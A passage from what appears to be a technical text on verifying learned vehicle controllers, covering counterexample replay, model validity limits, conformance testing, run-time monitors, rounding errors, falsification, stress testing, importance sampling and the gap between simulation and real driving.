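| Counterexample | Replay it on the nonlinear equations. If the car fails there too, the failure is real for those equations. If not, tighten the bounds and search again. | Replay it in the same way. If the car stays safe, add the remainder before searching again. |

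A search that includes the remainder returns a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, but the nonlinear car may never produce those disturbances. The replay therefore keeps only the starting state and simulates the nonlinear equations from there. A failure in the replay is a real failure of those equations however the search found it, so even a crude linear model can help find failures. A safe replay rules out failure only from that exact starting state, and a car that starts a millimetre away may still fail.

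The replay itself has to be accurate. The lane-keeping car makes this easy, because it drives along a circular arc while the steering angle is constant. With ω = (v/L) tan δ,

y(t) = y + (v/ω)[cos ψ − cos(ψ + ωt)]

gives its offset exactly, between readings as well as at them.

### The spike survives the replay

The failure that starts at y = 0.300 m gets slightly worse when replayed on the nonlinear equations. The spike commands 0.455 rad, and tan(0.455) = 0.489, so the nonlinear car turns 7.5% faster than the linear one. It crosses the 0.668 m limit about 0.25 s after the bad command and peaks at 0.97 m, compared with 0.93 m in the linear model. The counterexample therefore also holds for the nonlinear equations.

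### A spurious counterexample

Now suppose the car starts in the centre of the lane, pointing 0.33 rad (19 degrees) outward. None of its readings fall inside the spike, so only the linear part of the controller acts.

| Time (s) | Offset, linear equations (m) | Offset, nonlinear equations (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.450 | 0.441 |
| 0.4 | 0.649 | 0.634 |
| 0.52 (peak) | 0.677 | 0.660 |

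The linear car leaves the lane by 9 mm and the nonlinear car stays inside by 8 mm. The linear model drifts too much and turns too little, and here both errors exaggerate the danger. With the shortened spike, however, the bad command turned the car outward, so understating the turn made the linear model look safe when the nonlinear car failed.

Adding the remainder as a disturbance would not remove this false alarm, because zero is a permitted disturbance, and with zero disturbance the modelled car still follows the linear path out of the lane. The engineer has to keep splitting the range of headings, using a separate tangent for each part, until the bounds are tight enough to resolve a margin of 8 mm.

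### Where the kinematic model stops being valid

A replay on the nonlinear equations is only as accurate as those equations. The kinematic bicycle model leaves out tyre slip, but real tyres must slip slightly sideways to produce a cornering force. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) notes that the resulting mismatch grows with speed.

The usual measure of validity is lateral acceleration, which is v²/R at speed v on a bend of radius R. Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, give a limit of 0.5μg for the kinematic model, where μ is the road's friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. They used a vehicle model with nine degrees of freedom, including load transfer and tyre slip, to find the steering angle required to hold curves of various radii at various speeds.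 In the kinematic model, this angle depends only on the radius. The limit is the lateral acceleration at which the two models' steering angles begin to differ noticeably.

At 8.94 m/s, the lateral acceleration on the 22 m bends that Ghalan and colleagues used is 3.6 m/s², or 0.37g. On a road with μ = 1 the limit is 4.9 m/s², so the model is valid on these bends at speeds up to 10.4 m/s. If rain lowers μ below 0.74, the acceleration at 8.94 m/s exceeds the limit.

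| Situation at 8.94 m/s | Steering angle (rad) | Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | Lowest μ for a valid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest command in the region D ≤ 0.245 | 0.051 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| Bend of 22 m radius | 0.136 | 3.6 | 0.74 |
| Correction after the spike | 0.317 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| Command at the top of the spike | 0.455 | 13.0 | 2.7 |

The proof that a car in the region D ≤ 0.245 stays there forever concerns gentle driving, which the kinematic model describes well even on a fairly slippery road. The spike's command would require a lateral acceleration of 1.3g, which ordinary road tyres cannot deliver, so the real car would slide and turn less than the equations predict. In a rough calculation that caps the lateral acceleration at 1g, the car still reaches 0.75 m off centre after 0.4 s. With a cap of 0.5g, the offset peaks at 0.52 m and the car stays in its lane.

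The simulated car of Ghalan and colleagues can steer up to 70 degrees. At this speed on a dry road, the limit of 0.5μg allows only about 10 degrees, so a network could command many angles for which the kinematic model is not valid.

Published limits for other vehicle models disagree. *Model Validity in Observers* (Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle, 2025) cites two lateral acceleration limits for a bicycle model whose tyre forces are proportional to slip, 0.4g from one source and 0.2g from another. The model is valid on the 22 m bend only under the first limit. Yin and colleagues used a model of this kind, and their training bends reach 0.40g at 28 m/s on a 200 m radius. Bou Ghosn and colleagues tested four such models, some with more detailed tyres, against measurements from an Audi A6 in city traffic and on a test track. All four had serious errors beyond a certain lateral acceleration.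 The study did not include the kinematic model, so that model's limit of 0.5μg still rests on a comparison between two models.

### Slow steering, delay and sensor error

The example's equations let the front wheels change angle instantly. Polack and colleagues limited the steering rate in their planner to 0.5 rad/s. At that rate, wheels that start straight turn only 0.1 rad in the 0.2 s before the next reading. By then the car is at 0.318 m, already past the spike. The offset peaks at 0.51 m. A counterexample that still holds when replayed on the nonlinear equations could therefore be harmless in a car with slow steering, even on a road with perfect grip.

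Delay can also turn a safe loop into an unsafe one. If every command takes effect one step late, the spike-free loop multiplies deviations by 0.91 per step instead of 0.777, so the car still settles but more slowly. With a two-step delay (0.4 s), deviations grow by about 9% per step and the car weaves out of its lane. A stability proof that leaves out the delay is safe to use only if someone has measured the delay and found it short.

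Errors in the measured state also affect whether the result holds. The proof for the region D ≤ 0.245 tolerates an error of up to 0.019 rad in each command, and a heading measurement error of 0.024 rad (1.4 degrees) uses all of that margin. Errors in the measured offset affect the linear part of the controller much less, but the region includes offsets up to 29.76 cm and the spike begins at 29.8 cm, so a small error can put the reading inside the spike. If the measured offset can be wrong by 1 cm, the engineer has to shrink the region to D ≤ 0.237. Outside the region, the same error means that more cars may meet the spike, because any car within 1 cm of 0.300 m could be measured at exactly 0.300 m.

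Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the estimated state as the true state plus an error within fixed bounds. They then compute which starting states could lead to failure under the worst possible sequence of errors. One of their cases is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. Its equations are much like the car's, and a network estimates its sideways offset and heading from a wing-mounted camera. When the controller is simple enough for an exact calculation, the method also returns the harmful sequence of errors. For more complex controllers, a network verifier bounds the possible commands, and the result is sound but may be too cautious.

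Lin and colleagues point out that the bounds can always be made wide enough to contain every error that occurs in use. But an engineer has to choose the width from recorded images, and an unusual image may produce a larger error than any in the recordings.

### Conformance testing

Conformance testing compares the verified model with the machine directly. An engineer drives the car, records its starting state, its commands and its measured positions, and computes the model's reachable set for the same start and commands. The model passes if every measurement lies inside the reachable set for its moment. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states the full requirement, called reachset conformance, as

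𝒴ₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(vehicle) ⊆ 𝒴ₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(model) for every time step k and every test case m

where 𝒴ₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the set of outputs that are possible at step k of test case m. This condition is both necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the vehicle. If the model's set contains everything the vehicle can do and does not touch the unsafe states, the vehicle cannot reach them either. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the same argument to verify systems with bounded uncertainties.

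Suppose the linear model of the car has remainder bounds for angles up to 0.1 rad, and an engineer tests it by commanding a steering angle of 0.1 rad from straight ahead. The model predicts that the car will move 5.3 cm sideways in one step, and the remainder allows a deviation of 1.4 mm. A car whose wheels turn at 0.5 rad/s moves only 1.8 cm, so the model fails the test. The proof that included the remainder was correct for the nonlinear equations, but those equations do not describe a car whose wheels turn this slowly.

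The engineer can restore conformance by adding a larger disturbance. It has to cover the missing 3.5 cm of offset and 0.03 rad of heading, or about 0.14 per step in the measure D. A car at the edge of the region D ≤ 0.245 might then reach 0.33 after one step, so the earlier proof no longer holds. It is better to add the steering rate to the equations, which accounts for most of the difference and leaves a smaller disturbance to cover the rest.

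*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) automates the fitting for robots that touch objects, using linear equations that switch when contact begins or ends. The method searches for the model parameters and uncertainty sets that give the smallest reachable sets enclosing all measurements from the real robot. Small sets make a proof easier, but they leave little room for a run slightly more extreme than those recorded.

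Suppose an engineer records one number in each of 199 runs and sets the model's range from the smallest to the largest. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its number has a 1% chance of falling outside that range, because any of the 200 values is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest. A trajectory contains many numbers, so the chance that at least one falls outside its range is usually higher unless the engineer adds a margin. A proof based on such a model covers every state in the declared set, but the evidence that the model matches the car comes from a finite number of drives. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* states that engineers can check conformance for the recorded samples but cannot prove it in general.

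Reachability tools over-approximate by different amounts, so a measurement in a conformance test may lie inside the computed set only because the tool was imprecise. Safety proved on the model therefore carries over to the real vehicle if the proof uses the same tool as the conformance test or one that over-approximates more. If the proof uses a more precise tool, the guarantee is lost.

Because the test checks each moment separately, it can also accept behaviour that the model could not produce. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) points out that reachable sets do not preserve the connection between successive steps. A recording in which the car jumped from the left edge of one set to the right edge of the next would pass, even if the model could never move that far in one step. This does no harm when the property is a limit on the offset at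 every moment, but it would matter for a rule about how long the car may stay near the line, which depends on the whole trajectory.

### Monitors that check assumptions while the car drives

A run-time monitor repeats the comparison at every control step during normal use. The ModelPlex method (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such monitors from a safety proof. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) give the example of a car at position p > 0 that must never reach position zero and can choose its velocity v at least every T seconds. The proof covers every controller whose choices satisfy p + Tv > 0, and a description of all these permitted choices is called a control envelope. ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that compares the values before and after each decision. A network's command passes if the formula is true,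 and the monitor needs no access to the network's weights.

When a command fails the check, a simple fallback controller can replace it. If the network ranks several actions, the system can instead take the highest-ranked action that passes, an approach called shielding. A separate monitor compares the car's movement with the model and raises an alarm if the two do not match.

For the lane-keeping car, a monitor could compute D at each reading and switch to the controller's linear part whenever D exceeds 0.245. A car at 0.300 m and parallel to the lane has D = 0.30, so the monitor would discard the spike's command before it reached the wheels. A monitor that only compared the car's movement with the model would act too late, because the car is already in the losing set one step after the spike. Its tolerance would also have to exceed the sensor noise, since a tolerance of 1.4 mm would set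 off constant alarms.

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, applied the idea to Autoware, an open-source driving system used in research and on real roads. The controller is conventional, not learned. It steers along an arc towards a target point on the planned path and adjusts its speed separately. Ishii proved that, in a simplified model, the car always stays within a band around the arc and some sequence of permitted commands takes it to the target point at roughly the right speed. He then recorded Autoware driving 163 routes in two simulators, on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, and checked afterwards whether the model's assumptions had held. The table gives the results for tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, as shares of short stretches of driving, each towards one target point.

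| Outcome | Simple simulator | Physics-based simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Assumptions held, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Assumptions violated, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Assumptions held, target missed | 0% | 0% |
| Assumptions violated, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

In the recorded runs, the car never missed its target while the assumptions held, at any of the tolerances Ishii tried. The proof does not guarantee this, because it shows only that a suitable sequence of commands exists. About 16% of the stretches in the simple simulator and 23% in the physics-based one violated an assumption at some point, so the proof did not fully apply to them. Tightening the position tolerance from 20 cm to 5 cm reduced the share of stretches in which the assumptions held and the car reached its target to 64% in the simple simulator and 44% in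 the physics-based one.

The simple simulator uses the kinematic bicycle model and the physics-based one uses a physics engine, so the drop from 84% to 77% gives some idea of what the simpler equations leave out. These percentages exclude routes that produced no usable records, 7 in the simple simulator and 19 in the physics-based one. Ishii could not determine why many runs in the physics-based simulator failed, but they tended to fail on sharp curves. The experiment did not use a real vehicle.

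### A proved model and a simulator that disagreed

The ABZ 2025 conference set a highway-driving problem for formal methods, with a written specification and the simulator highway-env. Prebet and colleagues modelled one lane and two cars from the specification. They proved in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that a car whose controller stays within their envelope never collides, however long the trip. To stay within the envelope, a car following another must be able to stop in time if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. The reaction time and braking strength may vary within limits.

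The simulator differed from the specification in several ways. In the specification, the brake action always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default setting, it lowers a target speed by one notch, so braking makes a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s accelerate to 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues changed this setting and trained new networks. The simulated traffic also rarely braked hard, because its driving rules came from a model designed to study congestion. The simulator always gave the controlled car full braking power, whereas the specification allows less.

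Prebet and colleagues reported at the conference that the first network had no crashes in 1,000 ordinary simulated runs. A network verifier then took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network's choice falls outside the envelope. Such a choice does not always end in a crash, because the car ahead may not brake. They started simulations from examples in these regions and found 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all avoidable by braking. When the car ahead braked hard and the controlled car had only its guaranteed braking power, 996 of 1,000 runs with the network ended in a crash. Adding a monitor or a shield reduced the number of crashes to zero.

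A second, smaller network, trained with cars that often braked suddenly, had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking car ahead. But the verifier found 11,059 bad regions, and simulations started from these produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with a braking car ahead. The two networks' crash counts are not directly comparable, because the second verification included up to five cars.

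Some of these crashes appeared to contradict the proof. In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking car ahead, the simulated car crashed even when it made an emergency stop. The cause was the simulator's use of Euler's method, which can produce crashes that the equations themselves do not when the time steps are too coarse. A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop, but Euler's method with ten steps per second gives 41 m. With finer steps these crashes disappeared, while nearly all the crashes caused by the network remained.

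Prebet and colleagues trusted their model over the simulator because the specification supported the model, but they acknowledge that a simulator can also be right and a model wrong. Deciding which is closer to real traffic would require data from real traffic, which neither the proof nor the simulator provides.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs about networks assume exact real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that a controller with a correct safety proof can therefore be unsafe when it runs on a computer. In its example, a robot at distance p from a wall can only stand still or move towards it. Any speed v ≥ 0 is provably safe if the distance left after time T, p − Tv, is at least zero. But once the robot reaches the wall, the only permitted speed is exactly zero, and any positive error causes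 a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because repeated errors would still bring the robot to the wall, so it has to be able to reverse.

Teuber and colleagues express the requirement as a game in which one player chooses a command and an opponent then adds an error within a fixed bound. An envelope is robust if the first player can always choose a command that stays safe whatever error the opponent adds. This test exposed a weakness in a published envelope for cruise control, which relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. They revised the envelope, proved the new version robust, and then verified a network with 256 ReLU units against it. Allowing for errors raised the verification time from 2 minutes to 9.

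If a proof tolerates a controller error of known size, a compiler can use that tolerance to reduce the number of bits in the controller's arithmetic. For the robot, now able to reverse, a 32-bit version of the controller had a rounding error of at most 0.0000054, while the proof allowed 0.25. The tool Daisy produced a version with at most 17 bits that stayed within the allowed error and ran in 30 clock cycles instead of 68. Two aircraft collision-avoidance networks needed 42 bits when all their numbers used the same format. Such networks output one of a few fixed actions, so near the boundary between two actions, an error of any size can change the output. The proof then has to show that both actions are safe there.

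In the lane-keeping car, the region D ≤ 0.245 tolerates command errors of 0.019 rad, far more than standard 32-bit arithmetic would cause. Coarse number formats have a larger effect near the spike. If the software stored the offset in 8 bits across the 1.336 m range that keeps the car in its lane, successive values would be 5.2 mm apart. The spike is 4 mm wide, so it could fall between two values and never occur. But if one of the values were 0.300 m, where the spike peaks, every offset within 2.6 mm would round to it, and a 5.2 mm band of offsets would receive the full bad command. In both cases, analysing the exact network would give the wrong result for the software.

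## Searching for rare failures in simulation

The simplest way to look for failures in a simulator is to draw starting conditions at random, run the controller from each one and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After N runs without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 3/N.

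The obstacle-avoiding robot of Kresse and colleagues and the first highway network of Prebet and colleagues each completed 1,000 runs without a failure. Those runs bound each system's failure rate at 0.3% under the conditions sampled, which is consistent with all the failures the verifiers later found.

Suppose the lane-keeping car starts parallel to the lane, at an offset drawn uniformly from −0.4 to 0.4 m. If it starts within 0.61 mm of 0.300 m, it is over the line two steps later. The failure probability p is therefore about 0.0015, and about 2,000 runs give a 95% chance of at least one failure. Longer runs also include failures by cars that start near 0.326 m and reach the spike one step later, which roughly doubles p and reduces the number of runs needed to about 900.

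If the spike were a thousand times narrower but just as high, the tester would need about 2 million runs to see a failure within two steps. At two seconds per run on one computer, 2,000 runs take just over an hour and 2 million take 46 days. The verifier's query would still have five units, and two splits would still be enough to answer it. Rounding would eventually cause problems, because narrowing the spike this much raises the weight of 250 to 250,000. A linear-programming solver with a common error tolerance of one millionth in each inequality could then get the command wrong by 0.25 rad.

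The bound also depends on how the tester draws the starting conditions.

| Starting offset | Chance of failure within two steps | Runs for a 95% chance of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, −0.4 to 0.4 m | 0.0015 | 2,000 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 cm | 0.000054 | 55,000 |
| Normal, standard deviation 5 cm | 0.00000000015 | 20 billion |

The controller and its defect are the same in all three rows. A test record without failures supports a claim about driving only if the runs are independent and the distribution of test conditions resembles the one the car will meet. A thousand runs from the same starting state in a deterministic simulator count as one run.

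### Following a score towards failure

Falsification replaces blind sampling with optimisation. In the procedure Corso and colleagues describe, the tester states the safety property, defines a cost function to guide the search, chooses an algorithm, and runs it until it finds a failure or has covered enough of the possible scenarios. The usual cost function measures how close a run came to failing. For the lane-keeping car, it could be the difference between the 0.668 m limit and the car's largest offset.

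*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists the main optimisers, including genetic algorithms, tree search, cross-entropy optimisation and deep reinforcement learning. All of them do more runs under conditions similar to those where earlier runs scored badly. This works well if a failure develops gradually as conditions get worse. A car that brakes slightly too late stops closer to the obstacle at 15 m/s than at 10 m/s, so its score worsens as speed increases, and the search moves towards the speed at which it crashes.

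The spike has no such approach. The table gives the score for several starts under the linear equations.

| Starting offset (m) | Largest offset in the run (m) | Room left (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.568 |
| 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.468 |
| 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.371 |
| 0.299 | 0.553 | 0.115 |
| 0.300 | 0.93 | −0.26 |
| 0.301 | 0.554 | 0.114 |
| 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.365 |
| 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.268 |

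Outside the spike, the room left shrinks steadily as the car starts further out, so every optimiser that follows the score moves to the edge of the range at 0.400 m. The score helps once a run has landed in the spike. Starts that put the car in the spike, either immediately or one step later, cover about 8 mm of the range, while only 2.6 mm leads to a failure. Following the score therefore makes the target about three times as wide, but the search still has to hit it by chance.

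With the spike narrowed to 4 micrometres, guided search does worse than random sampling. In the cross-entropy method, the tester might draw 100 starts between 0 and 0.4 m, keep the ten with the least room left, fit a normal distribution to them and draw the next 100 starts from it. The ten will almost certainly lie between about 0.36 and 0.40 m. The fitted distribution has a mean near 0.38 m and a standard deviation of about 1.2 cm, so the defect at 0.300 m is nearly seven standard deviations from the mean. The first round had a 0.2% chance of hitting the defect, and later rounds have practically none.

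An experiment with a simulated car shows the same weakness. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives on forwards. They ran all 1,152 combinations of their test parameters in the CARLA simulator, then checked how many of the successes an adaptive search would have found. The search tried the extreme combinations first, then the boundaries between success and failure and a few points in the middle. It used 631 trials and found 181 of the 195 successes, but missed two small, isolated groups of them. A search that samples this way would miss a small, isolated group of failures, like the spike, for the same reason.

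Their results also show how much it matters how success is scored. Under the test software's built-in score, a run succeeded if it ended within 25 degrees of a full reversal. The pair of controller settings that ranked best by this score succeeded in 54% of trials, but no trial with those settings completed the turn while the controller was active. The car stopped short, typically at 158 degrees, then coasted the rest of the way.

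### Adaptive stress testing

A falsifier may return a failure that needs an absurd sequence of gusts. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets this up as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices in which each choice affects the next state and earns a reward. At every time step:

1. A solver chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's movement.
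2. The simulator applies it and lets the controller respond.
3. The simulator returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The solver receives a reward and uses it to improve later choices.

The reward for each step is usually the logarithm of that step's probability, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole run's probability. This alone would favour runs in which nothing unusual happens, so the reward also includes a penalty for ending without a failure. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023), the penalty is a constant plus an optional heuristic that ranks the harmless runs. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failing.

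Suppose the lane-keeping car starts 0.25 m off centre, and its offset sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If the first reading is 5 cm too high, the controller receives 0.300 m, which triggers the spike and sends the car out of its lane. An error close enough to 5 cm to do this occurs in about one run in 1,200. This is by far the most likely failure, because without the spike only errors of tens of centimetres could push the car over the line.

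The miss distance does not guide the solver to the spike. Errors of a few centimetres leave the car's largest offset at its starting value, so they all get the same penalty. If the tester scores the final offset instead, the solver learns to favour readings that are too low, because they make the car steer back more gently, but these readings are further from the spike.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using the method on a prototype of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, and the results contributed to the system's certification case. When the solver could not access the simulator's internal state, it controlled the run by choosing the simulator's random seeds. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found failures that were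 more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and it found them more efficiently.

Finding one failure gives little information about the others. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems in systems that learn to generate difficult traffic scenes. A generator rewarded only for bad outcomes may exploit a loophole in the simulator or settle on a few easy kinds of crash. If crashes are rare, it may receive too little reward to learn anything.

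### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often failures occur while making them happen more often than they would in normal driving. Let p(x) be the probability of a scenario x in normal driving, and let the tester draw scenarios from a different distribution q(x). The estimate of the failure probability is

P ≈ (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) W(xᵢ), with W(x) = p(x)/q(x)

where F is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. A scenario that the tester draws a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth, so the estimate is correct on average.

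In the last row of the first table, normal driving has a standard deviation of 5 cm. To estimate P to within 30% with 90% confidence, plain sampling needs about 30/P runs, or 200 billion. If the tester instead draws the starts evenly between −0.4 and 0.4 m, about one run in 660 fails, and each failure has a weight of roughly one ten-millionth. The same precision then takes about 20,000 runs.

The estimate is correct only if q gives some probability to every scenario that can occur and fail. If the tester knows about the failures at 0.300 m and samples only between 0.29 and 0.31 m, the estimate leaves out the group near 0.326 m, and nothing in the results would show that it is missing.

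Long scenarios cause a second difficulty. The weight of a scenario is the product of the weights of its steps, so it varies extremely widely between runs. Suppose a gust strikes at every control step, and the tester shifts its average by half a standard deviation to make failures more common. The average squared weight is e^0.25, or about 1.28, for one step, and e^12.5, or about 270,000, for 50 steps, which is ten seconds of driving. If those gusts had no influence on whether the car failed, shifting them would multiply the number of runs needed by the same factor.

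A tester may not notice the problem. In this example the weights average 1, but the typical weight is 0.002, and the average depends on a few runs with very large weights. A sample that contains none of those runs gives a failure rate that is far too low, but its results look consistent.

### Dense reinforcement learning

The remedy is to change the probabilities only at critical moments. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained the traffic around an automated car to do this. The other vehicles normally behave as they do in recorded human driving. At a critical moment, a network chooses the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Everything else keeps its natural probability, so the weights change at only a few steps.

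Training such a network is difficult because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. Feng and colleagues rate how critical each moment is, using an upper estimate of the chance of a crash in the next second or so. They then delete the uncritical moments from the training data and join the rest. In a preliminary task, where the network only had to make the tested car crash, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining steps, but made no progress with ordinary reinforcement learning.

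For the estimation task, the reward penalises crashes that have large weights, because these make the estimate unreliable. The researchers also found that the training data had to come from a fixed policy. When the network collected its own data as it learned, the crash rate during training rose, but the finished test environment underestimated the true crash rate.

They measured efficiency by the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

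| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the last two rows, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove on a physical track among simulated vehicles. The counts do not include the simulation needed to train those vehicles.

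Feng and colleagues checked the method in the two-lane setting by also running 234 million episodes of natural traffic. These produced about 37 crashes, a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per episode. The trained traffic caused about 10,000 crashes in 3.15 million episodes, a rate of 0.32%. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash matched those in natural traffic within the precision of the experiment.

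This version of the method varies only the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road. It would not speed up the search for a defect like the spike, which can send the car out of its lane on an empty road, because it would rate that moment as harmless and leave its probability unchanged. The estimated failure rate would still be correct on average, but the tester would have to wait for the failure to occur naturally. When it did, that run would have a weight near 1, compared with an average of about 0.00005 for the crashes that the trained traffic causes, so it would count the same as about 20,000 of them.

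### What simulation adds to a counterexample

Simulation can run the software that will go into the car, including image processing, planning and the delays between them, with nonlinear models of the tyres and suspension. The controllers verified in closed loop at ARCH-COMP are small, and none of the benchmarks they come from includes a camera. A simulator only has to execute the software, so a network with a hundred million parameters slows each run but doesn't make the method unworkable.

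Simulation also estimates how often a failure happens, which a counterexample does not. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, one start in 18,000 fails, and with 5 cm, one in 7 billion does. A developer deciding whether to delay a release needs to know which applies. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that a search designed to estimate the probability of failure also finds individual failures, including the most likely one.

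A frequency estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution. Halving the standard deviation in the example changes the failure rate by a factor of more than 300,000, and developers rarely have enough data to determine a distribution's shape six standard deviations from its centre. Results from a guided search cannot replace a frequency estimate. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that scenarios selected to expose failures do not directly show how often those failures occur in use.

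The two methods can be combined. Once a verifier has found the failing interval around 0.300 m, a tester can draw starts from that interval, replay them in the full simulator and weight the failures by how often such starts occur. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest using reachability analysis to decide which moments are critical.

### Which simulated failures recur on a real vehicle

A simulator can miss failures that the real vehicle has, which gives false confidence, or produce failures that the real vehicle does not have. More runs reduce the sampling error but not any error in the simulator's model. Engineers from several companies, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), said that the fidelity they need depends on the purpose. A simulator that is good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception, sensor effects or hardware timing.

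The 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 report at least two of four kinds of measurement, which are sensor data, vehicle motion, driving behaviour and safety outcomes. Even those do not necessarily trace an error in the sensor data to a changed test result. The survey therefore calls for benchmarks that run the same tests in simulation and in reality and report every combination of pass and fail.

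In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran a small experiment of this kind. They drove a small-scale car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the tests in a detailed simulation of the same car and rooms. One driving system was a single network that steered from camera images. The other was modular, with separate software to detect obstacles with a depth sensor, plan a path and follow it. Two intermediate set-ups used the real car, one with fully simulated sensor data and one with simulated objects inserted into real sensor data. The table gives the number of failed runs.

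| System and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed sensor data | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
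| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation overestimated how often the camera network would fail on the hard course and underestimated how often it would fail in the new room. The modular system had no failures in eight simulated runs on the hard course, which bounds its failure rate in the simulator at 31% with 95% confidence, but the real car failed in half its runs.

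Perception caused most of this disagreement. When given the true positions of the obstacles, the modular system passed all eight runs on the hard course, both in simulation and in reality. The simulated car's motion was also inaccurate, with a radius 45% too small in left turns, but the camera network still failed every run on the hard course when the real car's motion was used instead. A more accurate motion model would therefore not have corrected the main errors. The evidence comes from one small car and a few runs per course, so the rates themselves may not apply to road vehicles.

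The J-turn study compared a simulator with a full-size car, a Mini Cooper. In the 1,152 simulated trials, 16.9% met the acceptance criteria, whereas the controller's developers had reported 90.11% under the conditions used in training. Some of this drop has causes other than road conditions. The trials also altered two of the controller's own switching thresholds, although even the best pair reached only 56%. In a quarter of the trials, the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car in the scene, and none of those succeeded. Chandra Shekar and colleagues think the car was probably still settling on its suspension, which would make these failures at least partly a product of the simulator.

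The real car performed two J-turns, turning through 179 and 171 degrees, close to the average of 182 degrees in successful simulated trials. But the peak lateral acceleration averaged 17 m/s² in simulation and was only 1.6 and 4.9 m/s² on the real car. The real car's lower speeds explain part of this difference, but it also rolled about ten times as far, when its lower acceleration should have produced less roll. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

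This matters for the spike because whether the lane-keeping car crosses the line afterwards depends on how its tyres behave near their limit. A simulator that reproduces the car's path in ordinary bends could still get that tyre behaviour wrong. The J-turn study cannot show whether simulated failures of this kind recur on a real car, because the researchers, for safety, ran real trials only where the simulation predicted success.

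## Road testing and the mileage it takes

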